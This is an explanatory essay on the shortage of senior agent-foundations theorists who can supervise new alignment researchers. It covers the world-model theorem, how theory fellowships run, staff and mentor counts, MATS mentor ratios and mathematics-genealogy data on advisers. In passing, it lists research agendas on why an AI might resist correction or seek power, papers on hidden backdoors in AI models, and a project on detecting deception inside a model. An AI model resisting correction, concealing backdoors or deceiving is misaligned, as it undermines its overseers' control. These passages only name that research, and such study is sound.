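# The shortage of senior theorists who can supervise new alignment researchers

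## What agent foundations is and what supervising a newcomer involves

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, beliefs and optimization are. An agent here is anything that picks its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, the call for a small conference on the subject, describes the field as "fundamental, mathematical research into agency". Researchers in the field hope their results will help align advanced AI, which means getting powerful AI systems to act as people intend.

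Many newcomers enter the field through a theory fellowship, a funded programme of usually two to six months. The newcomer, called a fellow or mentee, does mathematical or conceptual alignment research under a mentor. Ideally the mentor is a senior theorist, meaning a researcher who has done original work in agent foundations or a closely related theoretical field and can judge which problems and approaches deserve a newcomer's time. Few such people exist. How much this matters depends on what a supervisor does from week to week and how much of it someone else could do.

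### One research question

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can reach many different goals without containing a model of its world, because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned the question of whether such an agent must contain a model into a theorem, and most of the work was defining its terms.

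The paper's world is a finite set of states and actions, with a fixed probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. An agent is any rule that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. It is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so a small δ means a good agent. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of the probabilities P.

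Under these definitions, anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch what it does can compute a world model whose error obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or copes with deeper goals.

The proof works by forcing the agent to bet. Suppose each push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and the door shuts again each time. A robot's goal is either to turn left and then see the door open on at most k of the next hundred pushes, or to turn right and then see it open on more than k of them. The robot has no influence over the door, so only its choice of bet matters. A competent robot turns right when k is 10 and left when k is 60. It must switch somewhere near 30, and dividing the switching point by a hundred gives an estimate of the probability without anyone looking inside the robot. If the robot does at least nine-tenths as well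 as the best possible, the error is at most about 0.05 by the formula above.

Richens and colleagues also prove an exception. If an agent optimizes only for the next outcome, its behaviour reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, even when it plays perfectly.

The original proof assumed an agent that never randomizes and that sees the whole state of the world. In a fellowship project at Dovetail, a small agent foundations research group, Cifuentes dropped both assumptions (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, 2026). If an agent randomizes, its world model can still be recovered from its choices, though less accurately, provided that δ is below one half. This condition makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin over every bet would do at least half as well as the best possible, and its choices would carry no information. Cifuentes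 also showed that the agent need only be good at a much smaller set of goals. Many questions in the field have the same form, which *Our Writings*, a list of Dovetail's publications, gives as "agents selected under criteria X has property Y", where Y might be a world model or a modular structure.

### Why experiments seldom settle such questions

Richens and colleagues ran an experiment in which they recovered world models from trained agents, and found that the errors fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is a good check on the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether their definition of a goal is the right one. Counting how often a door opens is an odd goal, and the project ideas that Dovetail offered applicants in 2025 include finding "a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result". A fellow could spend a whole term proving a correct theorem about goals that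 no AI system will ever have, with no failed experiment to reveal the problem.

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who co-leads Dovetail, places the field somewhere between mathematics and science. It studies something in the real world, but almost entirely with theorems and hard thinking, because the agents it is concerned with, those powerful enough to be dangerous by default, did not exist to experiment on. Altair also doubts that more data would help, since researchers already have a lifetime's experience of agents but lack an understanding of it. Altair's model is the theory of computation, and Altair supposes that Alan Turing did not rely on experiments to get through the difficulties of the 1936 paper that founded that field.

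An anonymous commenter rejected this in the longest reply to the essay, arguing that humans and present AI models are agents of a sort, and that testing a theory on the models takes little effort. The commenter added that computation may have been an unusually easy idea to formalize. The commenter's most serious objection was that theorists who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot find out that a theory is wrong for its purpose, even if its proofs are sound. Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that began as thought alone, including information theory and Turing machines. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists went on to test and repair them.

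I think the critic has the stronger argument on whether the field can do without experiments permanently. But this hardly matters for supervision, because neither side thinks that people working this way find out quickly when they are wrong. Experimental alignment research is easier for beginners. As Altair notes in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, a fellow doing experimental work can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run the experiment and analyse it within one term, and often has a coherent paper at the end even if the result was a surprise. A theory fellow on the wrong track may need someone else to point it out.

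The field is also pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. Altair, in *About this wiki*, warns that most researchers would accept very few statements about it without modification. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* cautions that the problems it lists lack well-defined success criteria, and that part of the work is to find definitions that others will come to accept. A doctoral student in an established branch of mathematics can look up the open problems and tell when one is solved. TsviBT, who spent about a decade on how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI) and has mentored others, tells newcomers in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that they cannot do the same, and says of the reading that "There's no list."

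Experienced people also disagree about how valuable agent foundations is. In the discussion under that advice, TsviBT imagines ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon, and compares most agent foundations work to their mathematicians "screwing around", which would eventually lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. So a newcomer who asks two senior theorists what to work on may well get different answers.

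A beginner in agent foundations lacks research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and drop failing approaches without guidance. People acquire it by making choices and seeing how they turn out. An experimenter may learn within days that a run was badly designed, but a theorist can need months to learn that a problem was a poor choice, so a beginner working alone gets few lessons in a year. A good mentor can teach some of these lessons in advance.

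### A theory fellowship, step by step

The first step is the application, which at Dovetail begins with a form and a short conversation. The applicant and the mentors then come up with concrete projects in a longer interview. Next, the applicant is paid to write a proposal and defends it in a final interview. Dovetail wants people who are ready for research in graduate-level mathematics, but it doesn't require prior knowledge of the field because, in its words, "No one is an expert in agent foundations".

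In a group this small, the interviews also determine who will supervise whom, because the interviewers are the mentors. Larger programmes have to match people deliberately. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from neuroscience, philosophy, mathematics and other fields into AI safety, uses its interview rounds to develop a proposal with each applicant and find a mentor for it, so applicants can arrive without a project.

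Then the fellow learns the background. Dovetail draws on probability, information theory, dynamical systems and several other branches of mathematics, and it estimates that a fellow needs more than half of the first term to see how the field's concepts relate to its research problems. Fellows read papers and textbooks, often together, and write explainers of other people's results. Altair encourages writing explainers because it helps fellows find exactly what they don't understand.

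The choice of a problem may start in the interviews, but it is hard to make well before this reading. The projects on Dovetail's list differ a great deal in how much they leave open. One is to extend a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd, from a paper on information theory, to several time steps, and the fellow who takes it knows roughly what success would look like. Another is to make progress on formalizing the fragility of value, the idea that an AI with almost the right values might still produce a world that people would hate. That fellow has to invent the statement before trying to prove it. Adapting the world-model theorem falls somewhere in the middle, since the proof exists but someone must decide what makes a set of goals plausible.

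From then on, Dovetail holds several meetings a week, some one-on-one and some for the whole group, because its research problems take a long time to explain and because talking produces new ideas. Pivotal, whose London fellowship is not specific to theory, gives each fellow a weekly meeting with an outside mentor and weekly support from a research manager. The research manager is a staff member who helps the fellow plan and stay on track but does not provide the expert's technical judgement.

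At the end of the fellowship, the fellow writes something up and usually presents it. PIBBSS closes with a symposium. Dovetail asks for a write-up even though it expects results to take longer than the first term. It also announces public talks by its fellows; Cifuentes spoke about the world-model theorem a few days before the date on the paper. Some fellows then get an extension. Pivotal offers strong projects further funding and mentorship. Dovetail treats the first term as a long work trial, after which it may keep a fellow on for up to a year. A theory fellow who has only just finished the background reading needs that time more than an experimenter who already has a paper.

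### What the supervisor does

The supervisor's work in all this comes apart into tasks that call for quite different people.

| Task | What it takes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching known material | Explaining definitions, theorems and proofs already in print | A course, a textbook, a group of peers |
| Choosing problems | Judging what is worth proving and small enough to finish | A senior theorist; a good problem list covers part of it |
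| Spotting dead ends | Seeing early that an approach will fail, or will succeed and not matter | A senior theorist; a peer or outside mathematician for purely mathematical failures |
| Checking proofs | Going through an argument line by line | A mathematician at home in the area, or a capable peer |
| Giving references | Vouching for the fellow's research to employers and funders | A senior theorist |
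| Encouragement and planning | Setting weekly goals, noticing that a fellow is stuck or unhappy | A research manager or peers |

A fellow who sets out to extend the world-model theorem needs some probability theory and patience to follow the existing proof, and a textbook and two peers are enough help. A senior theorist has to choose the reading list, but only once, because later cohorts can reuse it. A probabilist who had never heard of alignment could check the inequalities in Cifuentes's proof.

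The same probabilist would catch some dead ends. If the fellow hoped to recover a world model from agents that care only about the next step, anyone who had read Richens and colleagues could point to their proof that it is impossible. But the probabilist would have no basis for judging whether goals about counting door openings are too strange for us to learn much from the theorem about real AI systems, or which other goals would be less strange. The fellow needs help with those judgments from someone who has thought for years about what advanced agents might be like and has seen earlier formalizations go wrong.

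A mentor can also help too much with choosing problems, because a fellow who takes a ready-made problem may finish it without getting much practice at choosing one. TsviBT advises mentors of strongly motivated newcomers not to tell them whose view to accept on a key question, and to keep advice abstract, as a climbing coach might suggest trying more varied methods without saying where to put a foot. TsviBT also has an exercise that beginners can do without a mentor: invent a complete proposal for a safe AI, find out why it fails, and repeat this many times. Peers can both make the proposals and look for flaws, but they cannot easily tell whether they have found the deepest flaw or only the first one.

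Supervising a newcomer also involves writing references. A research manager can help with the application, but the reader of a reference wants to know whether the fellow's theorem was worth proving. In a pre-paradigmatic field there is seldom a published standard for judging this, so the letter's value depends largely on its writer's standing and knowledge of the work.

Research managers can take over much of the rest. *About my Job*, by a former research manager at MATS, a large mentorship programme for alignment research, lists weekly goals, well-being, comments on drafts and help with applications among the manager's duties. Research supervision is mainly the mentors' job. ERA, which ran a fellowship on existential risks in 2023, divided the work similarly. The MATS manager found that deep technical knowledge was often unnecessary, since fellows can benefit from questions about priorities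 and uncertainties even when the person asking does not follow the details. But the manager also warns that too much support and too little criticism early in a project can set a fellow on an unfruitful path, and gives the example of a run of uninformative experiments. A theory fellow would have no experiments to look back on, and could stay on such a path for longer.

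## Headcounts and mentor lists: how many theorists there are

No register of senior theorists exists, so anyone counting them must work from lists made for other purposes, such as staff estimates for safety organisations, surveys of research agendas and the mentor pages of fellowships.

### A count by organisation

The widest headcount dates from September 2025 and came to 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at active organisations doing technical AI safety research, about twice what its author had estimated for 2022. One FTE is one full-time worker or the equivalent in part-timers. The author searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and reports what it finds, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

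The table labels four organisations "agent foundations". CORAL, the group around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, has 2 FTEs, Dovetail has 5 and Orthogonal has 1. The fourth, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit where much of the field began, is listed with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024. That leaves 8 active FTEs out of 620, or about 1.3%. Including the 4 at the Alignment Research Center, which is labelled separately as theoretical safety research, raises the share to about 1.9%. Goodfire, a single company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, had 29.

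Not all of those 8 could supervise anyone. Dovetail's figure probably includes some of the fellows it keeps on after their first term.

When the total appeared, a commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that it counted only staff at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. It missed the many academics who work on safety without using the name, as well as a number of Chinese groups. The commenter accepted that some employees of safety organisations work on other things, but expected the undercount to be much larger than this overcount. The list put the commenter's own centre at 10 FTEs, when the right figure was nearer 18. The author agreed that the total was only a proxy for the size of the field, and considered adding an "other" category for researchers who split their time.

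If every entry were too low by the same factor as the Berkeley centre's, agent foundations would have about 14 FTEs and its share would stay at 1.3%. But there are reasons to think the method misses theorists more often than other researchers. It gives each organisation a single category, so a theorist at a large organisation is counted under whatever most of the staff do. Jonathan Richens, whose theorem on world models is discussed above, works on safety at Google DeepMind, and the table puts all 30 of DeepMind's FTEs under miscellaneous research. Most independent researchers have no entry at all, although Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy each have one.

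Academics are harder to classify. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The 60 successful projects come from fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. Many times more academics are willing to work on alignment than one would guess from a list of 70 safety organisations. But few of them are likely to have worked on agent foundations, and a learning theorist with a first alignment grant may want as much advice as any fellow on which problems matter.

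### What became of MIRI's team

MIRI's 10 FTEs had outnumbered everyone else under the agent foundations label combined. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. The institute now wanted to persuade policymakers and the public that frontier AI development had to stop. According to its review of 2024, it had already scaled back its ambitions in alignment research while rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

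One surprised reader of MIRI's newsletter argued that the point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time, so an institute that wants a pause should also want to sponsor research on the problems that need solving during it. The reader also asked how Garrabrant, Abram Demski and their colleagues were "going to eat".

When Demski published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding. Much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that ended the team, and later into grant applications and job hunting.

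A member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and a copy of its 2026 team page on the reference site Longterm Wiki lists Sam Eisenstat, another theorist, under research. The table of organisations nevertheless counts MIRI's technical work as closed and has no individual entries for Garrabrant or Demski. Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Demski all continued to produce theory after 2024, so part of the fall from 18 FTEs to 8 comes from counting by employer.

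The closure probably did more harm to supervision than to research. An institute can pay a theorist to spend a day a week on someone else's problem, and it has an office where a newcomer can work. A theorist without a salary first has to apply for funding, which takes time away from both research and mentoring.

### A count by research agenda

A survey organised by subject can include people whom a list of employers leaves out. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into about 70 research agendas, and for most of them it gives some names, recent work and an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The reviewers were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each, but they asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts those researchers knew best.

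The review lists eight people under agent foundations: Demski, Eisenstat, Alex Altair, Thane Ruthenis, Alfred Harwood, Daniel C, Dalcy K and José Pedro Faustino. The other eight theory agendas are more specialised. Two concern corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

| Agenda | What its researchers study | Estimated FTEs | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Whether an AI that modifies itself keeps its goals | 1–10 | 1 |
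| Natural abstractions | How minds form concepts, and when one mind's concepts translate into another's | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Proofs about what powerful agents will tend to do, such as seek power | 1–10 | 6 |
| Other corrigibility | Why an AI might resist correction, and how to detect it | 1–10 | 1 |
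| High-actuation spaces | Ways to infer an AI's goals that do not depend on its hardware | 1–10 | 8 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety method works if it has enough data and computing power | 5–10 | 8 |
| Heuristic explanations | Ways to predict a neural network's rare behaviour without running it many times | 1–10 | 5 |

The estimates in the table add up to between 14 and 73 people, a range too wide to be much use. The sum also counts some people twice because the agendas overlap. Demski appears under agent foundations and is the only person named under tiling agents. Eisenstat appears under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and John Wentworth and David Lorell appear under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory.

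The table names 41 different people across its nine agendas. The last two agendas are closer to theoretical computer science than to the study of agents, and they largely describe the work of UK AISI and the Alignment Research Center. High-actuation spaces is a borderline case. Excluding these three agendas leaves 20 people. This is still two and a half times the figure of 8 from the list of organisations, though that list counts full-time equivalents and some of the 20 may work only part time.

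The count of 20 is too low because the review names only some of the people on each agenda. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the ten works listed under agent foundations but is not among the eight people named there. Garrabrant is not named under natural abstractions, despite being the first author of a paper listed there on a mathematical framework for causality. Arb Research cautions that an omission is not strong evidence about anyone's relevance.

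Some of the entries contain errors too. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the three papers credited to it had titles that did not exist, although the links led to real papers. Nobody reported a similar mistake in the theory entries. The two sources roughly agree where they can be compared. The review gives Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda 3 FTEs, close to the 2 that the list of organisations gives CORAL. Arb Research also thanks Kosoy for help, so the figure of 3 is probably more reliable than the many estimates of 1 to 10.

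### Who appears on mentor lists

Theorists who publish do not necessarily take on newcomers, so mentor lists are better evidence of who is willing. Two such lists exist for the AFFINE seminar, a month of study and discussion about how to align superintelligent AI. The seminar was held in the Czech countryside in spring 2026 and had places for 30 newcomers.

When applications opened, AFFINE announced twelve mentors by name and promised more. In its retrospective, it thanked nineteen. Only five people are on both lists: Demski, Kaarel Hänni, Jonas Hallgren, Linda Linsefors and a mentor who goes by Ouro. Together the lists contain 26 people, nearly one for every participant.

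Most of these mentors could give the seminar only part of their time. AFFINE had planned on two full-time mentors at the venue, Hallgren and Ouro. Others came for a while or joined remotely. Demski, for example, gave a remote talk on the ways a measure fails once people optimize for it. A talk takes an afternoon, but a fellow with a research problem needs someone who will come back to it every week for months.

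Only three of the 26, Demski, Kosoy and Elliott Thornley, are among the 41 people Arb Research lists as theorists. Arb Research credits at least three others of the 26, Wyeth, Jobst Heitzig and Jan Kulveit, with work under the same agendas. Kulveit's piece argues that AI assistants should have a direct line to their developers, which is quite different from proving theorems about agents. Thornley and Wyeth were only on the first list, so the retrospective thanks just four of these six.

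A newcomer could learn a great deal from any of the other twenty. Byrnes has his own research programme on brain-like AI, and Richard Ngo and Vojta Kovařík work on the theory of many interacting agents. But a fellow wondering whether a new definition of a goal was worth a term's work would have perhaps half a dozen people on these lists to ask, and some of those would know only part of the subject. AFFINE's organisers took a similar view of the supply, writing that "There simply are not that many truly good mentors to go around". They had other reasons for preferring that participants teach each other, but they had also just spent months recruiting mentors.

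Larger fellowships cover theory as one subject among many. In the autumn 2026 programme at MATS, theory was one of seven tracks, alongside others such as empirical research, systems security, biosecurity and founding new organisations. The theory track can include mathematical work on how neural networks learn, so a theory mentor at MATS need not know agent foundations.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Pranjal Garg in December 2026, uses a different unit, the projects and mentor streams that fellowship programmes make public. Garg had read many mentor pages while applying for research jobs and fellowships, mostly without success. Garg collected the public projects and streams from MATS, Pivotal, SPAR (which pairs mentees with mentors for part-time research) and AI Safety Camp (where teams form around a proposed project), and tagged each with its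 research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn to do.

This is a good way to see what newcomers can apply for, but it is hard to convert into a number of mentors. SPAR (2026) alone offered 137 projects in its spring round. Two mentors may share a project, as Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun did with one on detecting signs of deception inside a model, and one mentor may offer several. Garg's tally also covers only four programmes, and leaves out Dovetail, Iliad and AFFINE, which specialise in theory. Any theory share calculated from it would describe the general fellowships and miss some of the places where a newcomer is most likely to find a theorist.

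### How many, under three definitions

Roughly 20 to 50 people work in agent foundations, including beginners. Arb Research names about 20 people under the six closest agendas. The upper figure adds the top of its FTE estimates for five of those agendas to the eight people listed under agent foundations itself, which gives 51 with some double counting. Both figures would be higher if they included everyone who works on asymptotic guarantees, heuristic explanations and high-actuation spaces, but many of those people do not study agents as such.

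Fewer have original results. Of the 20 named people, at least twelve have work on the review's lists, which cover a single year. Twelve may be too high, because Altair's two entries are an essay about the field and the retrospective on Dovetail's fellowship, and some of the others wrote proposals or arguments without theorems. It may also be too low, because one year's work is a poor guide to a career and the lists credit several theorists who are not among the 20, including Wyeth, Garrabrant, Heitzig, James Payor and Marcus Hutter. A range of 10 to 25 seems fair. This excludes people such as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose papers on hidden backdoors in AI models are listed under corrigibility. Goldwasser is certainly a senior theorist in a neighbouring field, but a publication list can't show whether someone like that could tell a newcomer which questions about agents are worth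 asking.

About 5 to 15 theorists are available to mentor, which is the smallest and least certain of the counts. The lower end is Altair, who supervises fellows at Dovetail, plus Demski, Kosoy, Heitzig and Kulveit, who all helped at AFFINE in 2026. Wyeth and Thornley had at least agreed to help there. The upper end allows for theorists who mentor only at MATS, Iliad or PIBBSS (now called PrincInt), and it would require more than half of the people with original results to be taking mentees at once. None of the five supervises full-time, since they all have their own research, and some gave AFFINE only a small part of a month.

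## Programme records: how many newcomers one mentor can take

If 5 to 15 theorists are available to mentor, they could supervise anything from a handful of newcomers to more than a hundred, depending on how many each can take at once. Theory fellowships are too small to establish how many that is. The fullest records come from MATS, which reported in January that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 (MATS, 2026). Most of its projects are experimental, so its figures may not apply directly to agent foundations.

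### Fellows and mentors at MATS

The number of fellows per mentor at MATS has fallen from more than four to little more than one.

| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The first row comes from MATS's *Summer 2022* and the second from a retrospective by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, who work at MATS. The winter figures come from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Its summary counts 20 mentors, but a later section names 23, and using that number would lower the ratio to 2.7. The last two rows come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and the 2026 numbers date from before that programme began. A newer programme ended on 4 December, but MATS's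 *Autumn 2026* gives no headcount for it. A job advertisement from February, MATS's *Program Talent Manager* (2026), mentions more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors per cohort.

Many mentors now share the work, so the fall in the ratio doesn't mean that each can handle fewer people. For summer 2026, MATS planned a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations would pitch projects to one group of fellows. Each project would have a primary mentor, and some would also have co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. If the headcount includes those co-mentors, a hundred mentors may offer much less than a hundred times the attention of one primary mentor.

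The number of fellows per mentor also varies widely around the average. In winter 2023–24 Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, took ten of the 63 fellows, which left 53 for the other 19 mentors. Nanda chose the ten from 30 people who had completed a month of remote training and a research sprint in pairs. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so he had about five projects to follow. A mentor's limit may depend more on the number of projects than on the number of people.

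Limited funding also lowered the winter ratio. MATS asked each mentor for a maximum number of fellows but could not afford to fill all the places, so most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for. The ratio of 3.2 therefore reflects MATS's budget more than the number of fellows mentors thought they could manage. Rocket and colleagues nevertheless call mentor time their limiting constraint, and in interviews in late 2025 employers complained to MATS of a shortage of supervisors.

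A survey of the winter mentors helps reconcile the two. Of those mentors, 95% said another fellow would have taken time from their own projects, but only 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows. Most could therefore have taken one more by doing less research. That tradeoff is worse in agent foundations, where perhaps 10 to 25 people have original results and any research a mentor gives up is a noticeable part of the field's output.

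MATS does not lack volunteers overall. For summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied, and the programme ended up with 57. But these totals are weak evidence about any one subject, and willing mentors don't always find suitable fellows. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the mentor's standard.

### Hours and ratings

Rocket and colleagues estimated that in summer 2023 mentors often had only one to two hours a week to talk with fellows about the technical side of their research. The following winter, fellows estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them. The median was 2.0 hours a week and the mean 3.0, because a few mentors gave much more time than the rest. MATS now tells fellows to expect a weekly meeting of at least an hour, plus messages.

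These figures measure a mentor's workload only roughly. They leave out the time a mentor spends reading drafts alone. But if three fellows attend the same one-hour meeting, each can report an hour, although the mentor spent only one.

Fellows rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 8.1 in winter, and 38% of the winter fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. When MATS asked mentors how likely they were to recommend the winter programme to other researchers, they gave it 8.2. They gave their fellows an average of 8.1 when asked how strongly they thought each one should receive support to continue. By January 2026, fellows' average rating of the latest programme had reached 9.4.

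MATS collected all these ratings itself, from people who had just spent ten weeks or more in a programme that most of them had worked hard to get into. An average over all fellows also can't show whether a mentor with eight fellows gives each one less support than a mentor with two. The written comments are more relevant to that question. One winter fellow met a remote mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, and did the project mostly alone or with help from others. Another called a mentor's time extremely valuable and wished for more of it.

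A survey that MATS sent to alumni of its first four programmes provides better evidence. Seventy-two people answered, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 72% considered mentorship either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% gave their peers one of the same two ratings. The mentors who provided less value were generally those with very little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. The survey gives no threshold for "very little" time, but it suggests that a mentor who keeps taking on more people will eventually start to fail them.

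The winter fellows also rated their own research taste at the start and end of the programme. On the scale, 5 meant noticing when they were stuck but not necessarily knowing where to go next, and 8 meant usually finding fruitful directions on their own. The average rose by 1.35 points in ten weeks. MATS had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from doing full-time research rather than from having a mentor.

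Mentors improve with practice too. The winter mentors thought their mentoring ability had increased by 18% on average. One expected to take two or three interns the next summer, but might otherwise have felt confident taking only one or two. If this is typical, a theorist's first year of mentoring is a poor guide to how many newcomers they could eventually take.

### What research managers took over

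MATS first tried to relieve its mentors with coaches. In summer 2023, five coaches offered fellows help with planning, productivity and careers. Of the 60 fellows, 49 used the service, for 160 hours in total, and ten people accounted for half of that time. One reason for having coaches was that mentors help decide who may stay on after the main programme, so fellows may not want to tell them about difficulties. But the coaches usually did not meet the mentors, so if two fellows with the same mentor but different coaches had the same problem, nobody would notice.

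That autumn MATS tried a different arrangement with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and wrote up the answers in a weekly report. Perez found that the notes provided "almost all of the value" of one-to-one check-ins. MATS then made research management its main form of support, and 92% of the winter fellows who answered the final survey had met a research manager at least once.

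Research managers could let each mentor take more fellows if they saved the mentor enough time, but the savings that winter were small. The median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over the ten weeks, and the average was 8.9 hours. A mentor who spends three hours a week on each fellow would need 30 hours over the ten weeks to take one more. Most mentors (57%) also said they would probably not have found the time to give the same support themselves, so research managers mostly gave fellows help that they would otherwise have gone without. One manager's work even seems to have added to the mentor's hours, because the mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after hearing through the manager what the fellows wanted.

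Rocket and colleagues expect the savings to matter more once MATS has the money to give mentors all the fellows they ask for. Research managers already make it easier for a mentor to step back. When MATS reviewed the four-month extension that followed the winter programme, it found research management more helpful than in the main phase, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows worked more independently.

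One research manager can also look after many more people than one mentor. GovAI runs fellowships in AI governance, and its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes a role that includes weekly meetings with each of 10 to 15 fellows. By 2026 every MATS fellow had a research manager, and according to MATS's job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), a manager may specialise in theory. This could help with a complaint from the winter survey, in which 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. But anyone experienced enough to judge whether a new definition of an agent is worth pursuing would be a senior theorist, whom a theory fellowship would probably rather have as a mentor.

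### Why theory may need more time

In the discussion below the retrospective, co-author Ryan Kidd wrote that 44% of the winter fellows worked on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and 8%, or about five people, on agent foundations. Five people would hardly affect the average mentor rating. If all five had rated their mentors 4 out of 10 and the other 56 respondents had given 8.5, the average would still have been 8.1.

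A mentor can review an experiment quickly when the fellow has kept good records. One MATS mentor who works on controlling untrusted AI models uses a weekly one-hour meeting to go through each fellow's research log. A theory fellow may have only half a definition and a proof with a gap. To give useful feedback, the mentor has to understand what the fellow is trying to define, which may take an evening of preparation. One mentor in a theory fellowship found it hard to follow four such projects at once.

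Theory projects also last longer, and MATS expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends. A mentor who continues to advise them has less time for the next group.

Abram Demski's stream studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Demski offers each fellow an hour alone every week and holds a two-hour meeting for the whole group, so two fellows take four hours of meetings a week and six take eight. If Demski also spent two hours a week reading each fellow's work, two fellows would take eight hours. Demski hopes to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week, and warns that excellent mathematicians with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. These fellows would need more of Demski's time.

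The Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, gives each fellow at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Fellows also typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about those researchers' work. A theorist without an institute has no such colleagues to help with supervision.

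Theory fellows could also take less of a mentor's time than experimental fellows. A theory mentor has no code to debug or computing budget to manage, and a fellow attempting a long proof may prefer to work for two weeks without meetings. Nobody has published mentor hours separately for theory and experiment. Still, the theory fellow's need for someone to judge the direction of the work seems likely to outweigh these savings, at least until the fellow has settled on a problem.

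### Advisers and students in mathematics

Mathematics has much longer records. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians, their advisers and their students, goes back to the seventeenth century. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, used it to study whether advisers who train many students produce students who do the same. They concentrated on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, whose records are the most reliable, and counted how many students each later trained.

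The number of students each mathematician trained fitted a mixture of two groups. Mathematicians in the first group trained about 10 students each over a career, while the second group averaged about one student for every two mathematicians. These averages barely changed in 60 years, but the share of mathematicians in the first group changed a great deal with the two world wars, the beginning of the Cold War and large increases in academic funding.

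An adviser who supervises ten doctoral students over a 35-year career, with each doctorate taking four years, has slightly more than one student at a time on average. Advisers may well have been able to take more, but the figure suggests that close supervision in a theoretical subject has usually meant small numbers. The comparison with a fellowship is loose, since fellows stay for months rather than years.

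Malmgren and colleagues tested whether an adviser's total was related to the students' later totals by comparing the real genealogy with shuffled ones. They repeatedly swapped the advisers of two mathematicians who had graduated in the same year, while each mathematician kept the students they later trained. After many swaps, any link between the adviser's total and the student's is due to chance. They made 1,000 genealogies this way, and another 1,000 in which they swapped advisers only if the advisers had also graduated in the same year as each other. The second set rules out effects that come only from the age gap between adviser and student.

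Students of advisers who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than the shuffled genealogies predicted. Among advisers who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the adviser's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer than expected.

Malmgren and colleagues suggest that advisers with few students may have given each one more attention, and that prolific advisers may have had less to give as they grew older. They also point out that students choose their advisers. Students who wanted to train many students themselves may have sought out advisers who were still rising and avoided those who were already famous. The data cannot separate these explanations. In *New scientists, better mentors?*, an article about the study in the magazine The Scientist, Amaral advised graduate students to think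 carefully before choosing someone at the top of the field, who "might not remember as well what it was like to be a starting scientist".

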